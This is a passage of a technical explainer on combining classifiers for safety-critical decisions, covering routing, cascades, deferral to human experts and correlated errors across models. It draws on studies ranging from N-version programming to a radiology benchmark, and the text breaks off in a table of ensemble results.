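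Confidence routing has a clearer advantage when the non-expert members make the same mistake. Suppose a photograph shows a death cap. One model gives probabilities of 0.8 for death cap, 0.1 for an edible lookalike and 0.1 for a third species, while two others give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Averaging gives 0.40 for death cap and 0.43 for the edible species, so it selects the wrong one. Confidence routing selects death cap because it uses the first model, which is the most confident. Bause and colleagues observed such a case in their experiments, where one confident member prevailed over a mistaken majority.

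The example works only because the best-informed model is also the most confident. One confident mistake would reverse the result, as it did under the most-confident-member rule.

### Discussion compared with fixed averages

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* tested groups of five copies of one language model. Each copy gave a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and the five then exchanged their reasoning over five rounds. In some groups, prompts gave the copies different roles, such as doctor or careless student.

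A simple model of social influence fitted these discussions well. In that model, each copy repeatedly moves part of the way towards the others, and the final answer is a weighted average of the initial ones. The weights changed from question to question, so the discussion worked like soft routing without a separate router.

The researchers compared the accuracy of the discussions with a plain average of the initial answers and with the best fixed weights they could fit. They tested three language models with four styles of prompt, which gives 12 comparisons for each dataset:

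| Dataset | Discussion against plain average | Discussion against fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (300 difficult exam questions) | better in 12 | better in 11, worse in 1 |
| BBQ (300 questions that test for social bias) | better in 9, equal in 1, worse in 2 | better in 5, equal in 1, worse in 6 |
| CommonsenseQA (100 questions) | better in 5, equal in 1, worse in 6 | better in 1, equal in 3, worse in 8 |

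On MMLU-Pro, the gain over the plain average ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and many of the intervals around the figures overlap. Each copy could also read the others' reasoning during the discussions, so the gain may come partly from better arguments. The gain is therefore weak evidence for routing itself, and on the other two datasets fixed weights did about as well or better.

The results on influence are more worrying for safety. A copy's confidence relative to the others was the main predictor of how much it swayed the group, and copies that resisted changing their answers became the most influential. Competence also predicted influence, but less strongly. Bause and colleagues warn that confidence isn't necessarily grounded in competence.

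*OPERA*, the biomedical system that gives its members a weight for each class, also adjusts the weights for each image. It runs every member on every input, so this too is soft routing. Its developers added the components one at a time, using a set of retinal photographs and measuring how well the scores ranked images with a disease above images without it (the AUC, where 100 is perfect):

| Version | AUC |
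|---|---|
| Best single member | 85.29 |
| Plain average | 85.33 |
| Weights learned from each member's record | 85.75 |
| … adjusted to the incoming images | 86.03 |
| … with temperatures for each member | 87.24 |
| … with separate weights for each image | 88.06 |

The complete system beats the plain average by 2.7 points. The separate weights for each image account for only 0.8 of those points, and the temperatures account for more.

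OPERA's rule for images on which the members disagree also calls for some caution, because a member's weight rises very steeply as its score approaches 0 or 1. With the mushroom scores of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.95 from the previous section, the second model would get about 30,000 times the weight of the third. The system would in effect follow the 0.02 and call a poisonous mushroom harmless. This is very close to using the most-confident-member rule in cases where strong disagreement is a good reason to ask a person.

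### Cascades

A cascade runs its members in sequence. The first usually needs little compute. If it is confident enough, its answer stands. Otherwise, the input goes to a second member, which may be slower or more specialised.

*When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) is a typical example from content moderation. The researchers trained a small language model to detect sexist posts. If the model's confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts its label. Otherwise, the post goes to a panel, in which a larger model plays several characters, including a linguist, a psychologist, a lawyer and a layperson. The characters give opinions and debate them, and then a judge model decides.

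The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of warnings that are correct. On a benchmark of tweets, better training of the small model raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.826. Adding the panel then raised it to 0.839, a smaller gain.

The large models in the panel scored 0.71 to 0.74 when each labeled all the tweets alone with a simple prompt, which was worse than the small model. They still helped with the tweets that the small model was unsure about. A model's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in the second stage, which receives an unusual selection of inputs.

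A cascade can correct only the errors that its first member makes with low confidence. In the invented example, A misses 30 rare dangers. If A has low confidence on 10 of them and passes these to C, then C catches about 9. The other 20 are labelled harmless and never reach C. An overconfident first member is therefore particularly harmful, and a better second member would not catch the dangers it misses this way.

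*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues) shows how these errors build up in a cascade of three models that recognise road signs. Each model has its own gate, a separate network that estimates from the image how likely the model is to be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the model answers; otherwise, the image moves on to the next gate. The later models were trained on images that the earlier gates had not accepted. If no gate's estimate is above 0.9, the system rejects the image, and a car could respond by slowing down.

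They tested it on 12,630 images of 43 kinds of sign. Adding up the counts they published gives this breakdown:

| Stage | Images | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First model answers | 7,358 | 700 (9.5%) |
| Second model answers | 1,309 | 161 (12.3%) |
| Third model answers | 430 | 142 (33.0%) |
| System rejects | 3,533 | – |

Overall, the cascade got 64.1% right and 7.9% wrong and rejected 28.0%. The first model alone would have got 62.5% right and 37.5% wrong. Nearly all of this improvement comes from rejecting images. When Aldomà and colleagues forced the cascade to answer every time, it got 67.3% right and 32.7% wrong.

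The first gate caused 700 of the 1,003 remaining errors by accepting images that its model misclassified. It also passed along 1,234 images that the first model would have classified correctly, and later models misclassified 49 of them. The third gate's estimates were much too high. It accepted only images with an estimate above 0.9, but a third of the answers were wrong. The networks were small and fairly inaccurate, so better ones would make fewer errors at every stage. The breakdown doesn't distinguish a harmless confusion between two speed limits from a missed stop sign.

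### Choosing the next expert by local competence

The order of a cascade need not be fixed. Turkoglu, Bary and colleagues (2026), in *CADS*, built an image classifier that chooses each next model according to what the previous one found difficult. It has 12 models to choose from, and the largest needs more than a thousand times as much computation per image as the smallest. For each image, the system proceeds as follows:

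1. It runs a cheap model and makes a list of plausible classes. The method, called conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to decide how long such lists must be to include the correct class with a chosen frequency. A list of one class suggests an easy image, and a list of three or more suggests a hard one.
2. If the image needs another opinion, the system looks up which models have done best when the first model confused the same two classes. It weighs this record against each model's accuracy per unit of computation.
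3. It combines the answers so far in a weighted average. A model's weight depends on its overall accuracy and on its accuracy for the class that is currently in the lead.
4. It stops once the average is confident enough and the last two models agree, or when no models are left.

Routing selects one classifier for each input based on local competence, meaning how well it handles similar inputs. For a photograph that might show a death cap or an edible *Amanita*, a mushroom app could call the model with the best record at telling those two apart.

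On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, CADS classified 89.66% correctly, compared with 88.77% for the best single model. On images of tissue samples, it reached its target accuracy with about 12 times less computation. Turkoglu and colleagues describe the baseline for that saving both as running models cumulatively and as running a heavy model, so the exact comparison is not entirely clear.

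The tests of the separate parts are more informative. At a fixed computing budget on CIFAR-100, a fixed-order cascade classified 84.36% of images correctly. Choosing the next model by its record on similar confusions raised this to 86.01%, and adding the new weights raised it to 88.26%. The uncertainty measure mattered far less, since replacing the conformal lists with the model's ordinary confidence lowered accuracy only to 88.00%.

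Before small adjustments, CADS requires a confidence of 0.9 to stop processing an easy image but only 0.7 for a hard one. The lower threshold saves computation on images that may never become clear, but it would need changing in a system where misses are dangerous. A mushroom app using it would accept the hardest photographs at the lowest confidence, unless the designer sent them to a person instead.

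### Learning to defer

Learning to defer extends routing to people. The system trains a classifier together with a second component, the rejector, which decides for each input whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, explain the standard formulation. The system pays one cost if the classifier answers and is wrong, and another if it defers and the expert is wrong. When all errors cost the same, the best rule is to defer if

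$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \ge \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The expert should answer input *x* when they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top answer. This rule differs from abstaining whenever the classifier is unsure, because it also depends on whether the expert would do better.

Treating both kinds of error as equally serious leads to bad decisions about mushrooms. Suppose a classifier gives a mushroom a 90% probability of being harmless. The expert misses 5% of poisonous mushrooms and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless ones, so they have an 81.5% chance of being right about this one. Under the rule above, the classifier answers "harmless" and the forager runs a 10% risk of poisoning.

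With costs of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, as in the FungiTastic benchmark, the ranking changes. The expected cost is 10 if the system answers "harmless", 0.9 if it answers "dangerous" and 0.68 if it defers. The expert is less accurate than the classifier but misses fewer dangerous cases, so deferring is best as long as the expert's time doesn't cost too much.

When to consult an expert also depends on how accurate that expert is, so a rejector trained on one radiologist's decisions may send the wrong cases to a replacement. Strong and colleagues estimate a new expert's accuracy for each class from a few past cases. They first assume that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the expert gets *t* out of *n* cases right, the estimate is $(t+1)/(n+2)$, and the method also measures how uncertain that estimate is. An expert with 4 out of 5 correct gets an estimate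 of 0.71, while one with 40 out of 50 correct gets 0.79 with much less uncertainty.

The rejector then compares these estimates with the classifier's output. Strong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 28% over earlier methods on images of skin lesions, blood cells, retinas and liver tumours when the system worked with experts who were not included in its training. The approach is likely to work least well for rare dangers, because a new doctor may have only one or two past cases of the disease.

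### What a guarantee for a gate covers

Most routers come with test results but no guarantee. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) tried to provide one for a gate that uses only the input to choose between an accurate, compute-heavy model and a lighter one that is easier to interpret. An input counts as a violation if the lighter model's error exceeds the heavier model's by more than a tolerance.

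The gate learns to predict which inputs are safe for the cheap model. The designers then take about 300 fresh inputs on which they know both models' errors. For each possible threshold on the gate's score, they count how many of these inputs would go to the cheap model and how many of those are violations. From these counts, they calculate an upper limit on the true violation rate, allowing for chance. They use the lowest threshold for which this limit is at most $\alpha$. If no threshold qualifies, every input goes to the expensive model.

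The claimed guarantee is that the true violation rate among the inputs sent to the cheap model will exceed $\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. This is supposed to hold for any gate and any kind of data, even if the gate's scores are badly calibrated. But it has several limits that matter for safety:

- The future inputs must resemble the fresh ones, as if someone had shuffled them together and dealt them out at random. If the mix of inputs changes, the guarantee no longer applies.
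- The limit applies to the average over all inputs sent to the cheap model. A small group, such as rare dangers, could have a much higher violation rate.
- The expensive model is the standard of comparison. If both models mistake a death cap for an edible species, the cheap one has done no worse, and the input counts as safe.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It relies on a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order and normally has to stop at the first one that fails. The published procedure instead continues past failures until a threshold passes. This gives unsafe thresholds several chances to pass by luck, so the true risk may be higher than $\delta$.

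Uddin and colleagues tested the gate on 35 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the accuracy of a neural network with given settings. With $\delta$ at 10%, the measured violation rate should exceed $\alpha$ in about a tenth of cases or fewer. It exceeded $\alpha$ in 12% of cases when $\alpha$ was 20%, in 21% when $\alpha$ was 10%, and in 36% when $\alpha$ was 5%. They attribute the excess to strict thresholds leaving few inputs to check, and to the fact that only borderline cases remained. Chance variation in the test sets probably also contributed. Even so, the method was least reliable at the strict limits a safety system would need. Two alternatives without this guarantee did much worse, exceeding a 10% limit in 62% and 88% of cases.

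The most successful setting sent 66% of inputs to the cheap model with an average violation rate of 12%. But at that tolerance, 82% of all inputs were safe, so sending everything to the cheap model would have produced violations on only 18% of them, which is already under the 20% limit on average. The gate was barely better than chance at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones.

The method can use other definitions of a violation, so a designer could count every "harmless" verdict on a dangerous input as one. The designer would then need about 2,300 labelled inputs that the gate accepts, with no misses among them, to show with 90% confidence that at most one routed input in 1,000 is a miss.

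### Inputs that belong to no expert

A gate whose weights add up to 1 always gives some expert the highest weight, even when no expert is suitable. If a mushroom app has one expert for *Amanita* and another for boletes, a photograph of a poisonous webcap, which belongs to neither group, still has to go to one of them. That expert may be very confident because none of its training examples looked like a webcap. Aggregation doesn't supply the missing knowledge either, but disagreement among the classifiers may show that something is wrong.

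Giving each member its own gate, as in the road sign cascade, avoids this problem in principle, because all the gates can reject an input. The cascade rejected 3,533 images. For 2,047 of them, none of the three models would have been correct, so forcing a choice among the models could only have produced errors. But at least one model would have been right about the other 1,486, so the gates also rejected some correct answers.

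Changes in the mix of inputs affect a router in two ways. The simpler one is that some kinds of danger become more frequent. If the invented example had 50 common and 150 rare dangers, instead of 150 common and 50 rare, the 80% router would miss 37 dangers and the majority vote would miss about 66. The router misses fewer because it still sends most of the rare dangers to C, while in the majority vote A and B still outvote C.

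That comparison assumes that the router still recognises rare dangers as well as before. If they also start to look different, for instance because a mushroom app becomes popular in another country, fewer of them may reach C. If only 30% do, the router would miss about 75 of the 200 dangers in the new mix, more than the vote would miss. Replacing a member can cause a similar problem, because the router learned from the old member's strengths and weaknesses.

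### What routing saves

Much of the interest in routing comes from the computation it saves. For the 10,000 inputs in the invented example, majority vote needs 30,000 model runs. A router that chooses between A and C needs 10,000, plus the computation for the gate. A cascade that starts with A and escalates 10% of inputs to C needs 11,000.

Uddin and colleagues estimate that their gate needs about a thousandth of the computation of their more demanding model, a forest of 1,500 decision trees. The gate also runs before either model, whereas a cascade has to run its first member on every input. Training the gate takes more computation, because the developers have to run both models on all the training examples to find where each one fails.

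The savings are largest when the second stage is a person. In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The time saved on easy cases can go to difficult ones, but only if the score rarely puts a cancer among the easy cases.

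## Why do different models make the same mistake?

The majority-voting results in the invented example relied on the assumption that the models' errors were independent. Real models' errors usually overlap, and how much they overlap largely determines how much a second or third model adds.

### What independence would give

Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently. The majority is right 97.2% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. Voting therefore removes almost three quarters of the errors. Five such models would reach 99.1%, and accuracy approaches 100% with more models. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it requires each model to be right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, voting makes things worse. Three independent generalists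 that each detect 40% of the rare dangers would detect only 35% of them by majority vote.

The models' errors also have to be independent across the whole mix of inputs, and they aren't when some inputs are harder than others for every model. In the table below, each model is right 90% of the time overall, and the three models err independently on any single input. The last column gives the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 if the two models err on exactly the same inputs.

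| Mix of inputs | One model right | Majority of three right | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 90% | 97.2% | 0 |
| 80% that every model gets right, 20% that each gets right half the time | 90% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 85% that every model gets right, 15% that each gets right a third of the time | 90% | 88.9% | 0.63 |

In the second row, voting does not improve accuracy, even though no model's answer depends on another's. All the errors fall on the same fifth of the inputs, where each model is right only half the time, so a majority vote is also right only half the time.

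### How correlation limits an average

A similar limit applies to averaged scores. Suppose *M* models score the same input, each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from its mean), and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *M* variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

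Suppose the errors of $M$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is inversely proportional to $M$ when $r$ is 0, but when $r$ is positive it never falls below $r\sigma^2$, however many models there are. Averaging the $M$ models reduces the variance as much as averaging $M/(1+(M-1)r)$ independent models would.

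*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three commercial language models. Averaging three models with that correlation is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and averaging a thousand would be only as good as averaging 1.3. These figures don't account for any bias that the models share. If they all tend to give death caps low danger scores, averaging the scores won't reduce that bias.

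*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the equivalent limit for votes. It assumes that the models are equally accurate and that each model's answer is determined by a hidden score, part of which is common to all the models. If each model is right 90% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.77, a vote among an unlimited number of models would still be wrong about 7% of the time.

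In the invented example, voting would have no benefit if generalists A and B were nearly identical. They would always form a majority, so the vote would repeat A's answer. Misses would rise from about 35 to 45, and false alarms from 71 to 490.

### Separately written programs that failed together

The concern about shared failures comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter selects the majority output. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

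*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

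Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people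 make.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

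*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 working versions in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

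Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 across all possible groups of three. But one unusually bad version accounts for more than half of that 387, and the others average about 173. Voting was good at overruling this outlier but much less good at removing shared faults. At least one in twenty of the groups still failed on 419 inputs.

### Where shared mistakes come from

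Shared training data is one cause. Many image classifiers learn from the same few public collections, and large language models learn from much of the same internet text. If a collection has hardly any photographs of old, faded death caps, every mushroom model trained on it will have the same gap.

Similar designs also lead to similar errors. For *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same data. On small photographs, two convolutional networks (a standard design for images) tended to fail together, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other designs. Among language models trained to classify financial news, errors were correlated more widely, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' shared architecture, the transformer. When they adapted the same pre-trained image models to several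 tasks, the ones that did badly on one task tended to do badly on the others. A weakness in a widely used base model could therefore affect products that seem unrelated. The models were deliberately left unoptimised, so these effects may be larger or smaller in practice.

Sometimes the input lacks the information needed to classify it correctly. A death cap mushroom grows from a cup-like sac at the base of its stem, and the sac is often underground. If a photograph shows only the cap from above, adding more models won't reveal the sac, but a second photograph might. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a test of 15 models. Nearly all of them failed some questions that referred to a document missing from the prompt, and another that depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data.

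Wrong labels in training data teach every model the same error, while those in test data make correct models appear to be wrong together, so the measured correlation is too high. For example, one of the Colombian questions had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one model received credit for it. Label errors don't seem to explain most shared failures, though. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, flagged 5.5% of their reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

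### How often language models share an error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, which covered 71 models and had three wrong options per question, this happened 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Exam questions often include a tempting wrong option, so some of the agreement above chance reflects the questions and not a similarity between the models.

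Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy would agree on about 60% of their joint errors, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. Sharing a company added only 2 percentage points.

The regression can't explain why more accurate models agree more. One possibility, similar to Knight and Leveson's suggestion about testing, is that models stop making careless errors on easy questions as they improve. Their remaining errors would then be concentrated on questions with a misleading option, missing information or a wrong answer key, which other good models also get wrong. The developers of the best models may also have come to use similar data and methods.

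Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

The Colombian results show how shared mistakes affect a vote. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best model's 0.905, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

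Manrique and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, as well as their average accuracy of about 0.75, so it would be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best. Correlated errors still limited the gain, since a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

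Spiro's correlation of 0.77 needs similar care. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors on each question therefore include the same outcome, which is enough to produce a correlation. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to the events or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models reason alike. Averaging them still achieves little, because the variance formula holds whatever causes the correlation.

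Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small language models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. To separate shared error from random variation, they split each error into the model's average error on that question and the variation between its repeated answers. The average error made up about 91% of the variance in a typical model, so averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7%.

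Using different models helped somewhat more. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which would make 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

When the models read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the average error per question barely changed. Discussion would therefore make errors harder to detect for a system that abstains when its members disagree.

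Correlated errors also limit forecasting ensembles. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, the official ensemble had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, compared with 67% for the best model and 87% for the median one. As in the Colombian test, the ensemble did much better than a typical model, but here it also slightly beat the best one.

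### From exam questions to missed dangers

Most of this evidence comes from language models answering multiple-choice or numerical questions. None of these studies measured how often several models call the same dangerous input harmless, and their figures don't translate directly into a miss rate.

The measure that Kim and colleagues used is uninformative when there are only two classes, because two models that both miss a danger necessarily give the same wrong answer. A more useful measure in that case is how often both models miss the same danger. If two models each miss 10% of dangers, they could both miss anywhere from 0 to 10% of them, and would both miss 1% if their misses were independent. A correlation calculated over all inputs doesn't show how often they miss the same dangers, since harmless inputs usually dominate it. Two models could raise the same false alarms and still miss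 different dangers.

Designers have to measure how often models miss the same dangerous inputs, which takes many examples. If two models never miss the same input in a test of 300 dangerous ones, the true rate of shared misses could still be about 1%. A veto rule also depends on this rate, since it can only work if at least one model detects the danger.

### Does diversity by design help?

The usual remedy is to choose or build members that differ. The best evidence comes from *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), which compared pairs of image classifiers, all 74 to 78% accurate. Some pairs differed only in their random starting points, while others came from very different training methods. The more the methods differed, the less correlated their errors were and the more accurate the combination was. Because the models were about equally accurate, better individual members can't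 explain much of the gain.

Training models to disagree has been less successful. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reviewed methods that train the members of an ensemble to be diverse and found that these methods rarely did much better than training each member separately, unless the designers had an additional source of data.

Superficial differences between models may not stop them from making the same mistakes. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices and withheld a different piece of information from each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among models that had lost only unimportant information.

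Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the correlation between models and measuring it again whenever one of them changes.

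Designers can also select ensemble members whose errors are independent, but independence alone isn't enough, because a model that guesses at random has perfectly independent errors and is useless. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) notes that accurate models tend to agree and fail together, so a measure of diversity may partly reflect how capable the members are.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a second model learned how to weight 15 language models, as in stacking. The size of a model's weight was related to the independence of its errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined probability. This may improve forecasts on average, but in a safety system a warning from such a model would make the input look safer. Designers can prevent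 this by requiring every weight to be zero or more.

If the input lacks the deciding feature, the members need different information as well as different designs. Dudley and Eisenberg likewise recommend adding new sources of data to disease forecasts. For mushrooms, a new source could be a spore print, the coloured powder that a cap leaves on paper overnight. A death cap's print is white, while its well-known edible lookalike, the paddy straw mushroom, leaves a pink one. A member that uses the print could detect a death cap that every model relying on a photograph of the cap would miss.

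## Why can a system fail when each of its models passes its test?

Developers usually test classifiers one at a time and report a miss rate for each. These rates don't show how often several classifiers miss the same danger, which determines how many dangers get past the whole system.

### What individual miss rates leave open

Suppose three members each miss 5% of dangers and the system takes a majority vote. Out of 1,000 dangers, each member misses 50, for a total of 150 individual misses. The vote misses a danger only if at least two members do, so each miss by the system accounts for at least two of the 150. The system can therefore miss at most 75 dangers, or 7.5%, which happens if exactly two members miss each of those 75. If no two members miss the same danger, the vote misses none.

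The individual scores thus allow any miss rate from 0 to 7.5%, and the vote can be worse than every one of its members. If a single warning is enough to label an input dangerous, the system misses only the dangers that all three members miss, so its miss rate lies between 0 and 5%. The table shows four ways in which the 150 misses could fall:

| Individual misses among 1,000 dangers | Majority vote misses | Misses if one warning is enough |
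|---|---|---|
| On 150 different dangers | 0 | 0 |
| Independent of each other | about 7 | about 0.1 |
| On 75 dangers, two members each | 75 | 0 |
| On the same 50 dangers | 50 | 50 |

Every member has the same test result in all four rows. Changing the rule from a majority to a single warning removes every miss in the third row but makes no difference in the fourth.

Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proved the general version. For an odd number *m* of members with an average error rate *p* below one half, the highest possible error rate of a majority vote is

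$$2p\left(1-\frac{1}{m+1}\right)$$

With *p* at 5%, this gives 7.5% for three members and 8.3% for five, and it approaches 10% as the number grows. Adding members therefore makes the worst case slightly worse. When many members vote, the system can get an input wrong by a single vote, even though nearly half of them are right.

For three members, it is easy to work out when a vote is worse than its average member. Let $w_k$ be the share of dangers that exactly *k* members miss. The vote misses $w_2+w_3$, and the average member misses $(w_1+2w_2+3w_3)/3$. The difference between the two is

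$$\frac{w_2-w_1}{3}$$

The vote is therefore worse than the average member if dangers that two members miss are more common than dangers that only one misses. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) calls ensembles that meet a more general condition of this kind "competent", and proves that a competent ensemble's vote never has a higher error rate than its average member. But an ensemble can be competent over its inputs as a whole and still fail the condition on dangerous ones, because most inputs are usually harmless.

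### RadSaFE-200

A radiology study shows in detail how far ordinary test scores can differ from safety. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 language models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. The models came from seven families and had between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters. All have publicly available weights, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models.

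Before any model ran, a radiologist reviewed all 865 answer options and marked as high-risk those that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel beside it, and the correct answer is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong answers are high-risk because they would lead to a different operation or an urgent surgical assessment. The third wrong answer is not high-risk because it names an overlapping condition that wouldn't change the treatment.

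Some of the high-risk options would deny a patient treatment, but others would force an unnecessary procedure, so a high-risk error is not always a miss.

Each model answered every question under six conditions:

- Closed-book: the model received only the question and the options.
- Clean evidence: it also received a short explanation, typically about 32 words, by a radiologist who knew the answer.
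- Conflict evidence: the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.
- Standard retrieval: passages found automatically in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- Agentic retrieval: a report from a separate AI pipeline that split up the question, searched Radiopaedia in several steps and summarised the evidence.
- Maximum context: as much retrieved text as the model could take in.

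Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times. Confidence is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and falls as the answers vary more. It measures how stable an answer is, and they didn't treat it as a calibrated probability. They counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80, which requires about nine in ten answers to be identical.

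| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence had by far the largest effect, but a hospital can't rely on having an explanation from someone who already knows the answer, so the comparison between the two kinds of retrieval is more relevant to practice. Moving from standard to agentic retrieval raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, which a developer would normally count as progress. But high-risk errors also rose slightly, their share of all errors grew from about 40% to 47%, and dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

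This may be partly because the pipeline produced one report per question and gave it to all 34 models. On one chest question, 18% of the models chose a high-risk answer with standard retrieval, and 100% did with the agentic report. On a brain-imaging question, the share rose from 12% to 91%. Other reports helped, and on one question the share fell from 53% to zero. A bad report can therefore make every model fail at once, however much their design and training differ, and testing the models without the pipeline would not reveal this.

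Confidence was little help in finding high-risk errors. In the closed-book condition, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. Rejecting answers with confidence below 80% would have let through about two thirds of the high-risk errors in the closed-book condition and more than three quarters with agentic retrieval.

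The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. In the closed-book condition, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of all high-risk errors. On each of those 15, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer, and on the worst question 33 did.

### When the models vote

Wind and colleagues also combined the models into four ensembles of three, chosen before the analysis, and took a majority vote. They define a synchronized failure as a question on which all three members choose the same wrong option. These are the closed-book results:

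| Ensemble | High-risk errors of the three members | High-risk errors of the vote | Synchronized failures |
|---|---|---|---|
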